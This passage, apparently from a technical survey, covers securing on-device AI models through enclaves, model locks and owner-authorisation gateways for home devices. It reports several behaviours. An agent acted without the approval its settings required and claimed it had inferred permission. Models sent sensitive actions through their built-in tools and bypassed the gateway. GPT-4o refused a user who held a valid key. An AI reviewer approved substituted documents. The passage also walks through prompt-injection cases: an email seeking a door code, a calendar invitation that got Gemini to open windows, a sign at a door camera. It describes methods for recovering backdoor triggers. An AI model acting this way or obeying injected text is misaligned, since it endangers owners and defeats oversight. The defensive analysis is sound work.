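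Hostile text may be a bigger problem for AISeal than hostile pictures, since its database is meant to hold messages from other people. If a stranger emailed an instruction for the assistant to include the owner's door code in its next message to the sender, the email, the door code and the assistant would all be inside the vault, so isolation from Android would not help. Ang and Jiang describe strict controls that let out only the intended answer, but here the door code would be part of the answer, and the controls would have to detect that it didn't belong there. Sada El-Balad also cautions that AISeal can't guarantee against leaks.

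Someone holding the device may be able to get round the isolation. TrustZone doesn't require the phone to encrypt its memory, so the TZ-LLM design doesn't cover attacks that read the memory chips directly. Nor does it cover attacks that measure the hardware's side effects. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a model's inputs by measuring electromagnetic signals from Google's Coral accelerator, a chip for small devices. Such inputs can include medical images or biometric data.

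Memory encryption doesn't stop every physical attack either. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes how attackers who controlled a server put a device between its processor and memory and fed old encrypted data back to the processor. The data was genuine but out of date, like the old signed firmware that rollback protection is meant to reject. DDRop works on enclaves in servers. Few burglars would put that much effort into attacking a doorbell, but someone might do so to get company secrets from a stolen phone.

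Enclaves also depend on the start-up process that loads them. The New Indian Express reports that Kaspersky found a flaw in the start-up code of several Qualcomm chips used in phones, cars and industrial equipment. In some cases, the flaw could give an attacker full control of the device. Manufacturers generally build this code permanently into the chip, so an update cannot replace it. TZ-LLM relies on a secure start-up to ensure that the enclave's software is genuine, so a flaw in the start-up code could undermine that check and the protections that depend on it.

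### Who decides what runs inside

The owner usually has little control over the enclave. In TZ-LLM, the secure start-up accepts only approved software for the enclave, and the enclave's operating system controls which program receives the model's key. The manufacturer normally controls both. An owner with root access to the phone could not replace the model in the enclave or inspect the existing one, because the design treats that owner as a possible thief. Independent researchers would have the same difficulty. The study of SafetyCore was possible because Google had left the model in an ordinary file.

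Google calls AISeal's vault "centrally managed". Several services will share it, and phone makers can put their own databases in it. An owner would probably need permission from Google or the phone maker to run another company's assistant in the vault. That restriction keeps malicious apps out, but the owner has to trust the assistants that the companies choose.

Microsoft recommends that organisations verify a customer-owned machine before they release models, sensitive data or passwords to it. A vendor can use this kind of check, called attestation, to keep its model off a phone that the owner has modified.

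Owners could use the same method to protect their data. A phone could keep the owner's diary encrypted until the enclave proved that it was running an assistant the owner had approved. If an update had replaced that assistant, the phone would refuse to decrypt the diary. For this to work, the owner would have to control the diary's key. Owner-set boot keys, covered in a later section, similarly let an owner decide which software a device will start.

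## Models that work only with the right key

A vendor can build a lock into a model so that it answers badly unless the device supplies a secret key. Unlike an enclave, the lock doesn't keep an intruder away from the model. Researchers developed these locks mainly to make copied models worthless to thieves. They do less to protect an owner against takeover, because the device is already supplying the key when an intruder gets in.

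### MMGuard ties a model to its app

Hua, Li and Wang (2021), in *MMGuard*, describe a tool that locks the model in an Android app without retraining it. The developer chooses a secret, and the tool turns it into a long series of random-looking numbers, $K$. It subtracts these from the weights $W$ of one or more layers and stores only the result:

$$W' = W - K$$

When the legitimate app runs the model, it regenerates $K$ and supplies it as an extra input, which the model adds back to recover $W$. A thief who runs the file in another app has only $W'$. In the researchers' demonstration, the stolen model labeled a dining table and chairs as a purse.

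MMGuard also replaces the app's inference engine with one that computes the model's hash at start-up and stops if the hash is wrong. The check added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up across five models, and the lock then added at most 16 milliseconds to each run. The tool worked automatically on 37 of 58 apps, according to Hua and colleagues, although the survey by Huang and colleagues gives the total as 43. It failed on apps with unfamiliar file formats or without the kind of layer it needs, which is found mainly in image models.

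MMGuard installs the lock by unpacking the app, swapping the engine and repacking it. An intruder could do the same to put back an engine without the check. Huang and colleagues list this as an open problem for the whole approach, because the check runs in app code that other people can take apart and change. Hua and colleagues intend the secret and the correct hash to be stored in an enclave or on a server, but the app still has to pass $K$ to the model in ordinary memory, where someone with root access could record it.

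### Locked neurons and missing weights

*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents EdgePro, which locks neurons instead of weights. EdgePro picks 5 per cent of the neurons in each layer at random and replaces their outputs with fixed secret values. It also multiplies each layer's output by a secret factor. The model trains on half the pictures with the right labels while these secrets are in place, and on the other half with wrong labels and no secrets.

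One model locked with EdgePro recognised 87.1 per cent of small photographs when it had the secrets and 11.7 per cent when it did not. Guessing would get 10 per cent right. Across 12 image models, the lock lowered accuracy with the secrets by 0.7 percentage points on average. It made four models between 18 and 113 per cent slower in tests on a server, not on the small devices EdgePro is meant for.

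The researchers also tried to break the lock by searching for the secret neurons. With only one locked neuron in a small digit classifier, the search succeeded in between 16 seconds and 28 minutes. It didn't have to find the right neuron, because fixing a different one could have a similar effect. With two locked neurons, the search took 13 hours when the attacker knew which layers to search, and more than 16 hours otherwise. Searching would take far longer with five per cent of every layer locked. However, the secret values have to be in memory whenever the model runs, and Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the device's memory at any time. Such an attacker may not need to search, but the researchers did not test reading the values from memory.

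Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, store the missing information in an enclave. In a model with more than 11 million weights, they changed 275, or 0.002 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 93 to 10 per cent. Changing the same number of randomly selected weights left it at 91 per cent, so the choice of weights matters. A program learns by trial and error which groups of weights affect the answer most. Within those groups, NNSplitter changes only weights $w$ that are close to a chosen value $c$:

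$$|w-c| \le \varepsilon$$

For this model, $c$ was −0.0012 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.00008. The original weights are so similar that the enclave can store the single value $c$ for all of them, along with their 275 positions. Most of the calculation runs outside the enclave with the wrong weights, and the enclave corrects the affected results after each layer.

A thief with some of the training data can partly repair the copy. Retraining another model on a tenth of the data raised its accuracy from 11 to 49 per cent, still far below the original 92.

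On the legitimate device, the enclave corrects the results every time. Huang and colleagues point out that hidden weights must still contribute to the right answer during authorised use, so an attacker could try to recover them. With NNSplitter, an intruder with root access might compare a layer's results before and after the correction and calculate the missing weights from enough pictures. Zhou and colleagues consider thieves who run the copy on another device, and they set aside flaws in the enclave.

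### Authority Backdoor

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a backdoor as a lock. The model gives wrong answers unless the picture contains a trigger, a pattern of 3 by 3 pixels that the authorised device adds to every picture. The researchers propose deriving this pattern from a hardware fingerprint, such as the tiny manufacturing differences between chips described earlier.

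Training combines pictures that contain the trigger and have the right labels with pictures that have no trigger and a randomly chosen wrong label. It minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{auth}} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{rand}} \ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde{y}_i\big)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures in a batch, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to picture $x_i$ and $\ell$ measures how far that answer is from the label. The first sum covers the pictures with the trigger and their right labels $y_i$, and the second covers the others and their wrong labels $\tilde{y}_i$. Raising $\lambda$ gives the second sum more weight, which discourages the model from recognising pictures without the trigger.

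The table gives the accuracy of one type of model, ResNet-18, in per cent. The last column shows the result of an attack described below.

| Test pictures | Guessing | Ordinary model | Locked, with trigger | Locked, no trigger | Locked, attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 categories | 10 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 6.0 | 94.3 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 1 | 76.4 | 69.9 | 13.7 | 68.4 |
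| Traffic signs | 2 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 9.4 | 97.6 |
| Photographs in 200 categories | 0.5 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 5.8 | 14.1 |

The 6.0 per cent in the first row is worse than guessing, because the training labels for pictures without the trigger were always wrong. To be wrong that consistently, the model must still contain some information about the right answer. In the other rows, the locked model does better than guessing, but not well enough to be of much use.

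Two standard tools for recovering triggers failed to unlock the model. On the small photographs in ten categories, Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors that missed HAMLOCK, restored accuracy to at most 31 per cent, and a newer tool called PixelBackdoor restored it to at most 37. Both look for a trigger that makes the model put every picture in the same category, whereas this trigger makes it classify each picture correctly.

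Yang and colleagues therefore designed an attack for their own lock. The attacker has a copy of the model and some labelled pictures, but not the authorised device. The attack changes each picture $x$ to

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a pattern and the mask $m$ sets how strongly it covers each pixel. The symbol $\odot$ means that the calculation is done pixel by pixel. A program adjusts the pattern and the mask until the model gives as many right answers as possible, while keeping the mask small. As the last column of the table shows, this restored almost all the accuracy on three of the four sets of pictures. A thief could use the copied model without ever learning the real fingerprint.

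An attacker can also try to break the lock by retraining the model on correctly labelled pictures. The researchers tested this on a version they had specially trained to resist it, and accuracy without the trigger stayed below 1 per cent. But they used only 100 pictures, whereas the thief in the NNSplitter test had up to a tenth of the training data, which would be 5,000 pictures for this set of photographs.

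### What randomised smoothing guarantees

To stop their own attack, Yang and colleagues added randomised smoothing, an existing method that makes a model's answers less sensitive to small changes in the picture. The developer adds random noise to the training pictures. To classify a new picture, the device makes many noisy copies, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

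Here $g(x)$ is the final answer, $c$ stands for each possible category, $\eta$ is the noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. If the winning answer has a probability of at least $p_A$, no change to the picture smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter it. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For a locked picture, this means that a wrong answer stays the same whatever trigger an attacker adds, as long as the trigger changes the picture by less than $R$.

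For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.9 and an answer wins on 80 per cent of the noisy copies, $R$ is about 0.76. A trigger of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 values. If each changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the change is $0.5\sqrt{27}$, or about 2.6. This is well outside the guarantee, which would cover a change that large only if the same wrong answer won on about 99.8 per cent of the copies.

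The real trigger must be outside the guarantee, because it has to change a wrong answer into the right one. So the guarantee can't rule out an attacker's trigger that changes the picture just as much. It also covers only changes to the picture, not retraining, and it applies only to the combined answer from the noisy copies. A thief who has the file can avoid the guarantee by running the model once on each picture without noise.

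Yang and colleagues do not report $R$ for any of their pictures, so the evidence that smoothing works is that their attack failed. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the same type of model after smoothing.

| Test pictures | Locked, with trigger | Locked, no trigger | Locked, attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 categories | 78.5 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| Traffic signs | 62.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
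| Photographs in 200 categories | 18.5 | 12.2 | 12.9 |

The attacker's trigger no longer helps, but the authorised user's accuracy on traffic signs has fallen from 99 to 63 per cent, which no carmaker could accept. Adding less noise preserves more accuracy but weakens the lock. With $\sigma$ at 0.4, the authorised user's trigger gave 86 per cent accuracy on the small photographs, and the attacker's still gave 55 per cent. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could also add noise to the search, which the attack as described does not do, and might find a stronger trigger.

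### Keys that unlock part of a language model

Developers can lock some of a language model's knowledge and leave the rest open. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer protected questions only if a key of ten random tokens appeared in the system prompt, the instructions an app gives the model before the user's text. One version protected medical advice, and another, facts about invented authors.

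The models handled 99.7 to 100 per cent of the medical test correctly, and 94.8 to 98.1 per cent of the test on authors. These figures include questions the models were supposed to answer, which made up most of the test on authors. The published precision and recall imply that, without the key, the three models still gave full answers to about 5, 43 and 69 of the 400 protected questions about authors, a failure rate of 1 to 17 per cent. On the medical questions, the rate was below 1 per cent.

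Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys on each model, and none worked. Guessing is hopeless because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ keys of that length. Retraining is a more serious threat. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that anyone with the weights can train the model to show the locked behaviour without the key, and that a few examples were enough in earlier experiments.

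Some newer designs avoid this by keeping the model or a secret on a server. *Locket* (2025), a scheme for selling extra chatbot features, assumes that customers can't access the weights. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) has separate keys for general, coding and maths use, but assumes that the attacker doesn't control a secret on the server. Neither assumption suits a model that has to work offline on a phone.

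El Feghali and colleagues lock a model's extra abilities behind a secret arrangement of its weights. The key is a list of swaps that rearranges about 5 per cent of them. Without the swaps, the published model works as an ordinary language model. Both arrangements are trained together from the start, because shuffling the weights of a finished model would ruin it. The researchers then teach the private material only to the rearranged version, while a penalty keeps the public version from changing.

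A small model recalled all 400 invented biographies in the test with the key and none without it. Even after the researchers retrained the public version on half the biographies, it revealed nothing about the other half. An attacker with part of the key got almost nothing until they had more than 90 per cent of it.

This is a much better result than SudoLM's, but the models had only 180 million and 650 million weights, and the researchers give no mathematical proof of security. The lock probably protects facts better than skills. One of the locked abilities was following instructions, which the model learned from a public dataset, so an attacker could train the public version on the same data.

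A model that requires a key may also refuse someone who has it. In an example from *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), GPT-4o was told to reveal a fact only to someone with the correct phrase, but refused a user who had supplied it. That rule was in the prompt, not trained into the model, but either kind of failure could lock an owner out of a home assistant.

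### An intruder on the legitimate device

An intruder with root access to the owner's device can use the model without stealing or guessing the key, because the device unlocks the model for them.

| Design | How the device unlocks the model | Does it detect a changed model? |
|---|---|---|
| MMGuard | The app supplies the key at every run | Yes, at start-up, unless the intruder removes the check |
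| EdgePro | The device sets the secret neuron values | No |
| NNSplitter | The enclave corrects the results | No |
| Authority Backdoor | The device adds the trigger to every picture | No |
| SudoLM | The app puts the key in the system prompt | No |
| El Feghali and colleagues' design | The device rearranges the weights in memory | No |

The intruder could often take the key as well. Anyone who can read one prepared picture can copy the nine-pixel pattern that Authority Backdoor's fingerprint produces, even if the fingerprint itself is impossible to clone. In El Feghali and colleagues' design, the file and the memory hold the same weights in a different order, so an intruder who compared them would find the swaps.

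None of these locks would have prevented the relabelling on the Wyze camera, because the edited settings took effect after the model had produced its output. The altered pictures would still have fooled SafetyCore, because the phone would have unlocked the model for them as for any other picture. A lock could have made those pictures harder to calculate, because the researchers would first have had to record the key on their own phone. Obfuscation and enclaves offer the same indirect benefit.

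MMGuard's hash check is more useful against takeover than its key. DeepPayload, the attack that adds a branch to a model, doesn't need the original weights, so its branch would work even in a model with disguised weights. The hash check would detect the branch and stop the model from loading. Like the earlier signature checks, it would need an enclave to withstand an attacker with root access. It would also miss a backdoor planted before the developer computed the hash.

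Refusing to load also creates a risk, because an intruder could switch off a security camera's detector just by damaging the model file. The camera should therefore warn the owner when a check fails. MMGuard's check at least stops the model openly, whereas a locked model without its key keeps running but gives wrong results. That is intended for a thief's copy but dangerous on the owner's own camera. If heat or ageing changed the chip's fingerprint too much, or an intruder removed the trigger, a camera using Authority Backdoor could report people as almost anything, with no error message.

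### If the owner held the key

In all these designs, the vendor or developer creates the key, and the device normally uses it without asking the owner. An owner who held the key could decide when the model runs. This would help most against an intruder trying to use a built-in model such as Chrome's. If the model stayed locked until the owner entered a code, an intruder who broke in overnight couldn't use it. The intruder could still wait until the owner unlocked it, or bring another model.

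Only some of these designs could give each owner a different key. EdgePro and Authority Backdoor would need a separately trained model for each key, and SudoLM has one fixed key for everyone. MMGuard's subtraction needs no training, so a phone could lock its copy of the model with the owner's key during installation. But if an owner only wants to keep the model switched off, ordinary file encryption would be simpler and safer. With either method, an owner who lost the key would have to install the model again.

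The owner could also use a key to approve changes. If the device accepted a new model or settings file only with the owner's signature, an intruder without the signing key couldn't install an altered one, provided they couldn't tamper with the signature check. Owners could still change their own settings, which they couldn't do if only the vendor could sign files. The signature would show that the owner had approved the file, but most owners couldn't tell whether the model inside it was safe.

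Even an owner-held key authorises only the use of the model, not each action that follows. Suppose an owner unlocks a home assistant, which then reads an invitation like the one that made Gemini open the windows. The key is valid and the model is unaltered, so the lock would not stop the attack. Huang and colleagues recommend limiting an assistant's permissions to the current task and requiring confirmation for sensitive operations. The owner would then have to approve opening the windows.

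## The device owner's approval of what the model does

Owner authorisation means that the device owner's rules or approvals, enforced outside the model, decide which of the model's actions take effect. The model only proposes an action, such as opening a window. A separate component checks the proposal against the owner's rules, then carries it out, refuses it or asks the owner. Microsoft recommends this arrangement for AI on customers' own devices. Ordinary program code should limit which actions the model can trigger, with what arguments and how often, and irreversible actions should require independent approval or a safety interlock.

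This component never reads the emails or invitations that can hijack a model, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. The most detailed designs so far are for software agents, which are language models that use tools to read files, send emails or make payments.

### aiAuthZ: rules and keys on another machine

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the check on a separate machine, called a gateway. The agent has no password or key for that machine, so hostile text can't make the agent read or rewrite the rules. For each action, the gateway determines who asked for it and whether that person is allowed to request it.

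Every message from a user carries a code that their software calculates with a secret key:

$$c = \operatorname{HMAC}_k\big(u,\ s,\ H(m),\ n,\ t\big)$$

HMAC is a standard method for signing messages when both sides hold the same key, $k$. Here it computes a code from the user $u$, the conversation $s$, the hash $H(m)$ of the message, a random one-time number $n$ and the time $t$. The gateway recalculates the code and rejects the message if the two codes differ, if the time is outside a 300-second window or if it has already received the number. The last two checks prevent someone from recording a genuine message and sending it again.

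To request an action, the agent must cite the latest verified message, which is valid only for a limited time. An email that appears to come from the owner has no valid code, so it does not authorize the agent to act.

The gateway then applies the rules in three steps. It first checks whether the user's role, such as owner, member or guest, allows them to use the tool. Next it checks the arguments, such as the recipient of an email, and finally how often the tool has run. It refuses any tool that the rules don't mention.

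Each decision goes into an audit log, where every entry includes a hash of the one before. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An intruder who controlled the gateway could still rewrite the whole log without detection, unless the owner kept a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

### What the tests of aiAuthZ measured

| Test | Result | What blocked the attacks |
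|---|---|---|
| Eight attack scenarios, 15 models | The 14 fully tested models refused 38–100% of scenarios; no attack got past the gateway | A rule reserving the tools for the owner |
| Nine cases based on documented agent failures | Blocked nine; a version without signed identity blocked four | Signed identity in five cases, limits on arguments in four |
| Banking tasks containing hostile text, two models | Blocked all seven requests that served the attacker, and one legitimate payment | A list of known payees |

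The perfect score in the first row was close to guaranteed, because Kodathala told the gateway that the requests came from a non-owner, and the rules denied non-owners the tools. But the test does show how uneven the models' own protection is. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused only half the scenarios. A content filter flagged four of the eight and missed the others because they read like ordinary requests.

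The second row is better evidence for signing messages. A gateway that can't identify who sent a request has to allow a tool for everyone or forbid it for everyone, including the owner. Kodathala rebuilt the logic of the rival designs for this comparison and did not run the original programs.

The banking test most closely resembles an attack on a home assistant. The hostile text was in material that the model read while working for the user, so the resulting requests carried the user's authority and the signed messages gave no protection. The list of payees blocked these requests, but it also blocked a genuine payment to someone new, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 per cent. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so in this test the gateway reduced usefulness without preventing any successful attack.

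Signed messages wouldn't have stopped the invitation that made Gemini open a window either, because the thank-you really came from the owner. Stopping it would have required a rule about opening windows.

The gateway made each decision in at most 0.03 milliseconds, so speed isn't an obstacle. A bigger problem is that the model can bypass it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

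### Rules that can only narrow the owner's grant

A home assistant may have rules from several sources, such as the owner, an app and a family member. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a way to combine them called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). The party responsible for the data sets the maximum that any agent may do. Rules for a particular agent can reduce this but never extend it. For the basic decision, the stricter answer wins:

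$$g = \min\left(g_{\text{owner}},\ g_{\text{agent}}\right), \qquad \text{refuse} < \text{hold} < \text{allow}$$

Lists and limits combine in the same way. Suppose the owner lets a camera share clips of up to 60 seconds with Ana, Ben and Carla, and an app's rule permits clips of up to five minutes with Ben, Carla and the app's maker. The camera may then share clips of up to 60 seconds with Ben and Carla only. Whoever writes the app's rule can't add the app's maker to the owner's list.

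OBPE also filters what the model reads. It could remove a door code from the owner's notes before an assistant reads them, so a hostile email couldn't get the assistant to reveal the code. This filtering can fail, as it did in four trials where agents worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the organisation's usual format.

Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated business systems. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. The table compares agents given only written instructions to follow the rules with agents that also had OBPE.

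| | Instructions only | Instructions and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task completed | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Part of the fall in completed tasks was intended, because some tasks required something forbidden. The researchers also chose tasks in which the rules would usually matter, so the figures don't predict how often OBPE would interfere with tasks at home.

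OBPE can hold a request until a person decides, and it refuses the request if nobody answers in time. The published version could not carry out a held request after approval, so the trials provide no evidence about how well people decide.

### Approval with a hardware-held key

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design centered on the owner's approval, which nobody has yet built or tested. It uses passkeys, the hardware-held keys that let people sign in to websites with a fingerprint or PIN. The owner first signs a mandate that lists the services an agent may use, the actions it may take and the actions that need fresh approval, and sets an expiry date. A separate program holds the agent's keys and signs routine actions under the mandate. For a risky action, the program sends a summary to the owner's phone, and the owner's signature covers only that action.

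Keeping a key in hardware doesn't help if the model can get the hardware to sign anything. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a system that lets agents request signatures on documents. If a person has registered a document's hash beforehand, the system rejects any document that doesn't match. If nobody has registered a hash, the system asks a person before signing. In 144 trials with three models, attacks succeeded 18.1 per cent of the time without the protections and never with them.

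An AI reviewer was much less reliable. It compared each request with what the person originally asked for, but when the researchers gave a substituted document a plausible name, the reviewer approved it in all 60 trials. An owner who uses a model to screen requests should therefore treat it as an extra filter and leave the final decision to fixed rules or a person.

### From software agents to home devices

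Refusal by default, limits on arguments and single-use approvals all suit a home. The gateway could run on a home hub, so the rules would still apply if the internet connection failed.

Tying each action to a recent message from the owner is harder with connected devices. A door camera usually acts because a visitor has arrived, not because the owner has just asked for something, so under aiAuthZ's normal procedure the camera couldn't even send an alert. Standing permission like Ganesan's mandate would suit it better, with fresh approval for anything risky.

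The lock or other device that carries out the action also has to enforce the decision. Many smart-home products follow Matter, a standard that lets devices from different makers work together, and Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.5.1* notes that version 1.5 added cameras and video doorbells. Nordic Semiconductor's *Access Control Guide* explains how a Matter device assigns control rights. Each device keeps a list of controllers, such as a hub or a phone app, and checks every command against it. There are four levels:

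- *View* normally lets a controller read the device's state.
- *Operate* normally lets it give commands and change ordinary settings.
- *Manage* covers configuration that a device type reserves for a higher level.
- *Administer* also lets it change the list of rights.

The device rejects a command from any controller that lacks the necessary access level. The controller that sets up the device normally names the first administrator. An entry in the device's access list can limit a controller to one function, but it has no field for the time of day, the reason for a command or the person behind it. If a hub forwards the owner's taps and also runs a language model, a lock receives both kinds of command from the same controller, so it cannot accept the owner's commands and reject the model's.

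Some locks add their own checks. Matter.js, a software library based on Matter 1.5.1, has a setting that makes the lock require a PIN with every remote command to unlock. A separate mode blocks all remote locking and unlocking through Matter, but it doesn't cover a manufacturer's own remote connection.

A PIN is weaker than a single-use approval because a compromised camera that forwards the PIN once can reuse it. The camera could also guess the PIN. After too many wrong codes, the lock stops accepting attempts for at most 255 seconds. If it allows five guesses between pauses, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes about six days. Trying all six-digit PINs would take more than a year and a half.

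Thermostats already have something closer to owner authorisation. With Matter 1.6, a controller can send a thermostat a suggestion instead of a command, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. The thermostat compares the suggestion with the user's preferences and recent adjustments. If it doesn't follow the suggestion, it gives a standard reason. A similar function for locks would let a model propose opening the door without having the right to open it.

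### Rules for a door camera

Suppose a door camera's model can send alerts, share video and ask a lock to open. The owner might write these rules:

| Request from the camera | Owner's rule |
|---|---|
| Send an alert to the household | Allow |
| Share a clip of up to 30 seconds with the household | Allow, up to 20 times a day |
| Share video with anyone else | Ask the owner each time |
| Open the front door between 7:00 and 22:00 | Ask an adult who lives there |
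| Open the front door at night | Refuse |
| Change these rules, or do anything not listed | Refuse |

A courier arrives at 18:03 and the model proposes opening the door. The lock creates a one-time number and sends the request to the owner's phone. If the owner agrees, the phone signs an approval with these contents:

| Field | Example | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device, $d$ | Front door lock | Opening the garage instead |
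| Action, $a$ | Open | Adding a new user to the lock |
| Arguments, $p$ | Once, then lock again after 30 seconds | Leaving the door unlocked |
| One-time number, $n$ | The number the lock has just created | Using the approval twice |
| Expiry time, $t$ | 18:04 | Saving the approval for later |

The phone calculates the signature as

$$\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{k}\big(H(d, a, p, n, t)\big)$$

with a secret key $k$ that stays in its security hardware. The lock has only the matching public key. It checks the signature and all five fields, opens the door and marks the number as used. Changing "once" to "until morning" would change the hash and make the signature invalid.

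For a lock, a public key is safer than the shared key that aiAuthZ uses. Anyone who copied a shared key from the lock could produce valid approvals, while a copied public key would only let them check approvals. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway in aiAuthZ could also produce valid approvals.

The phone should build its question from these five fields, not from text the model writes. Gemini wrote its own questions, which let Or Yair hide the one about the window. Here the phone would always display "Open the front door once", and the owner would have to answer with a fingerprint or PIN, which the model can't supply.

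Current Matter locks don't necessarily support such approvals, but an owner can get much the same protection by not giving the camera permission to operate the lock. The camera sends an alert, and the owner opens the door from a separate phone app.

### Three attacks on the camera

The owner's rules could run as a separate program on the camera or inside the lock. If they run on the camera, the lock has to trust the camera's commands.

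| Attack | Rules checked on the camera | Rules checked in the lock |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor holds up a sign telling the model to open the door | The program asks the owner, or refuses at night | The lock asks the owner, or refuses at night |
| Altered weights make the model recognise a burglar as a resident | The same, but the false label may mislead the owner | The same, but the false label may mislead the owner |
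| An intruder gains root access to the camera | The intruder removes the check and opens the door | The lock still demands an approval, but the intruder can send the owner false video |

Both arrangements work against the sign, provided the model can't edit the rules or control the lock another way. Altered weights are more dangerous because the owner may rely on what the model reports. A message such as "Your daughter is at the door" can lead the owner to approve quickly. The phone should therefore show the live picture and mark any name as the model's guess.

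An intruder with root access to the camera can bypass a check that runs on it. Without changing the rules, they can take the credential that the camera uses to command the lock and send the command themselves. An enclave on the camera could prevent this if it held both the check and the credential. Putting the check in the lock is simpler and also protects the door from other compromised controllers.

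But the owner still has to rely on a picture, and an intruder with root access could show an old recording of the daughter arriving home. The deceived owner would then send the lock a valid approval. Calling the daughter would expose the trick, and giving her her own code would make the remote request unnecessary.

The lock also can't stop the camera from sending video to a stranger. That requires a check between the camera and the internet. Yuan, Mazières and Zaharia (2022), in *Extricating IoT Devices from Vendor Infrastructure with Karl*, built a smart-home system in which a hub run by the user checks every data transfer. For example, an owner can block a smart speaker's sound from leaving the home unless a program has first turned it into a text command.

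With suitable rules, even a camera with malicious firmware couldn't send its video to outsiders. Yuan and colleagues assume that all internet traffic passes through their system, so a camera with its own mobile connection would bypass it. An intruder might also send the video to people on the owner's approved list, though this would rarely help the intruder much.

### The cost of asking too often

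Asking the owner about everything may seem the safest policy, but people make more mistakes when they have to answer many requests. If an owner gets $N$ requests a day and wrongly approves a share $e$ of them, the average number of days between wrong approvals is

$$T = \frac{1}{N e}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an owner wrongly approves 1 per cent of requests. With 40 requests a day, the owner gives a wrong approval every 2.5 days on average. With two a day, it happens every 50 days. This assumes equal care in both cases, but someone who has already tapped "approve" 39 times today is probably less careful with the fortieth request. If the error rate rose to 5 per cent, 40 requests a day would produce two wrong approvals a day.

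*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 permission systems for AI agents and reports on trying five commercial agents. It cites earlier research on other technologies, which found that people grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. That is good reason to expect people to wrongly approve agents' requests too, but the paper does not measure how often they do, so there is no reliable error rate to put in the formula.

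The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automatic decisions that users couldn't see or control well. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users couldn't approve actions in advance. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking, even with its permission set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, then wrote that it had inferred permission from the request.

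Twelve of the 21 research systems are designed to reduce the user's work, for example by accepting rules in everyday language or predicting them from the task. Twelve enforce the rules without relying on an AI model's judgement, and 11 define them in a mathematically precise form, but no system fully combines all three.

A door camera needs only a few rules, so its owner can avoid most approval requests. In the example, alerts never need the owner's approval, and the lock automatically rejects requests to open at night. A weekly time slot for the cleaner would remove another regular approval request. Millstone and colleagues suggest reviewing the rules whenever the number of approvals rises.

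An attacker may cause more requests, for example by pressing the bell until somebody approves one. If the owner wrongly approves 1 per cent of requests, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 39 per cent chance of at least one approval. A daily limit on requests to open the door reduces that chance, but the attacker can use up the limit and block a real visitor. The limit still seems worth having, because the owner can open the door from the phone.

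### When the camera does nothing

The main gap in owner authorisation is that it covers only the actions a model attempts. A camera that fails to report a burglar takes no action that anyone could refuse. Raising the confidence threshold on the Wyze camera stopped the detector's alerts, and would not have broken any rule in the example. Relabelling people as packages would also have complied, because the rules allow alerts and include no way to check whether they are true.

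A regular signal from the camera would reveal that someone had switched the camera off or cut its connection, but not that its detector was running and missing people. Ganesan proposes a signed signal of this kind, with the same limit, for the program that holds an agent's keys.

An independent sensor could expose a silenced detector without anyone having to inspect the model. Some Matter locks report when someone forces the door open, and the owner could have the hub send an alert whenever the door opens and the camera has reported nobody in the previous minute. The alert would come too late to stop the burglar from getting in. It would also cause false alarms when people left the house, unless an indoor sensor had detected them on their way out.

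Matter 1.6 makes some silent failures easier to notice. The Connectivity Standards Alliance says smoke and carbon monoxide alarms can now report when someone removes them from their mountings, and security sensors can provide a history of events. After a suspicious night, an owner could compare that history with the camera's alerts. The comparison is useful only if the same intruder doesn't control both the sensors and the camera.

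### Stolen phones, shared homes and misuse by the owner

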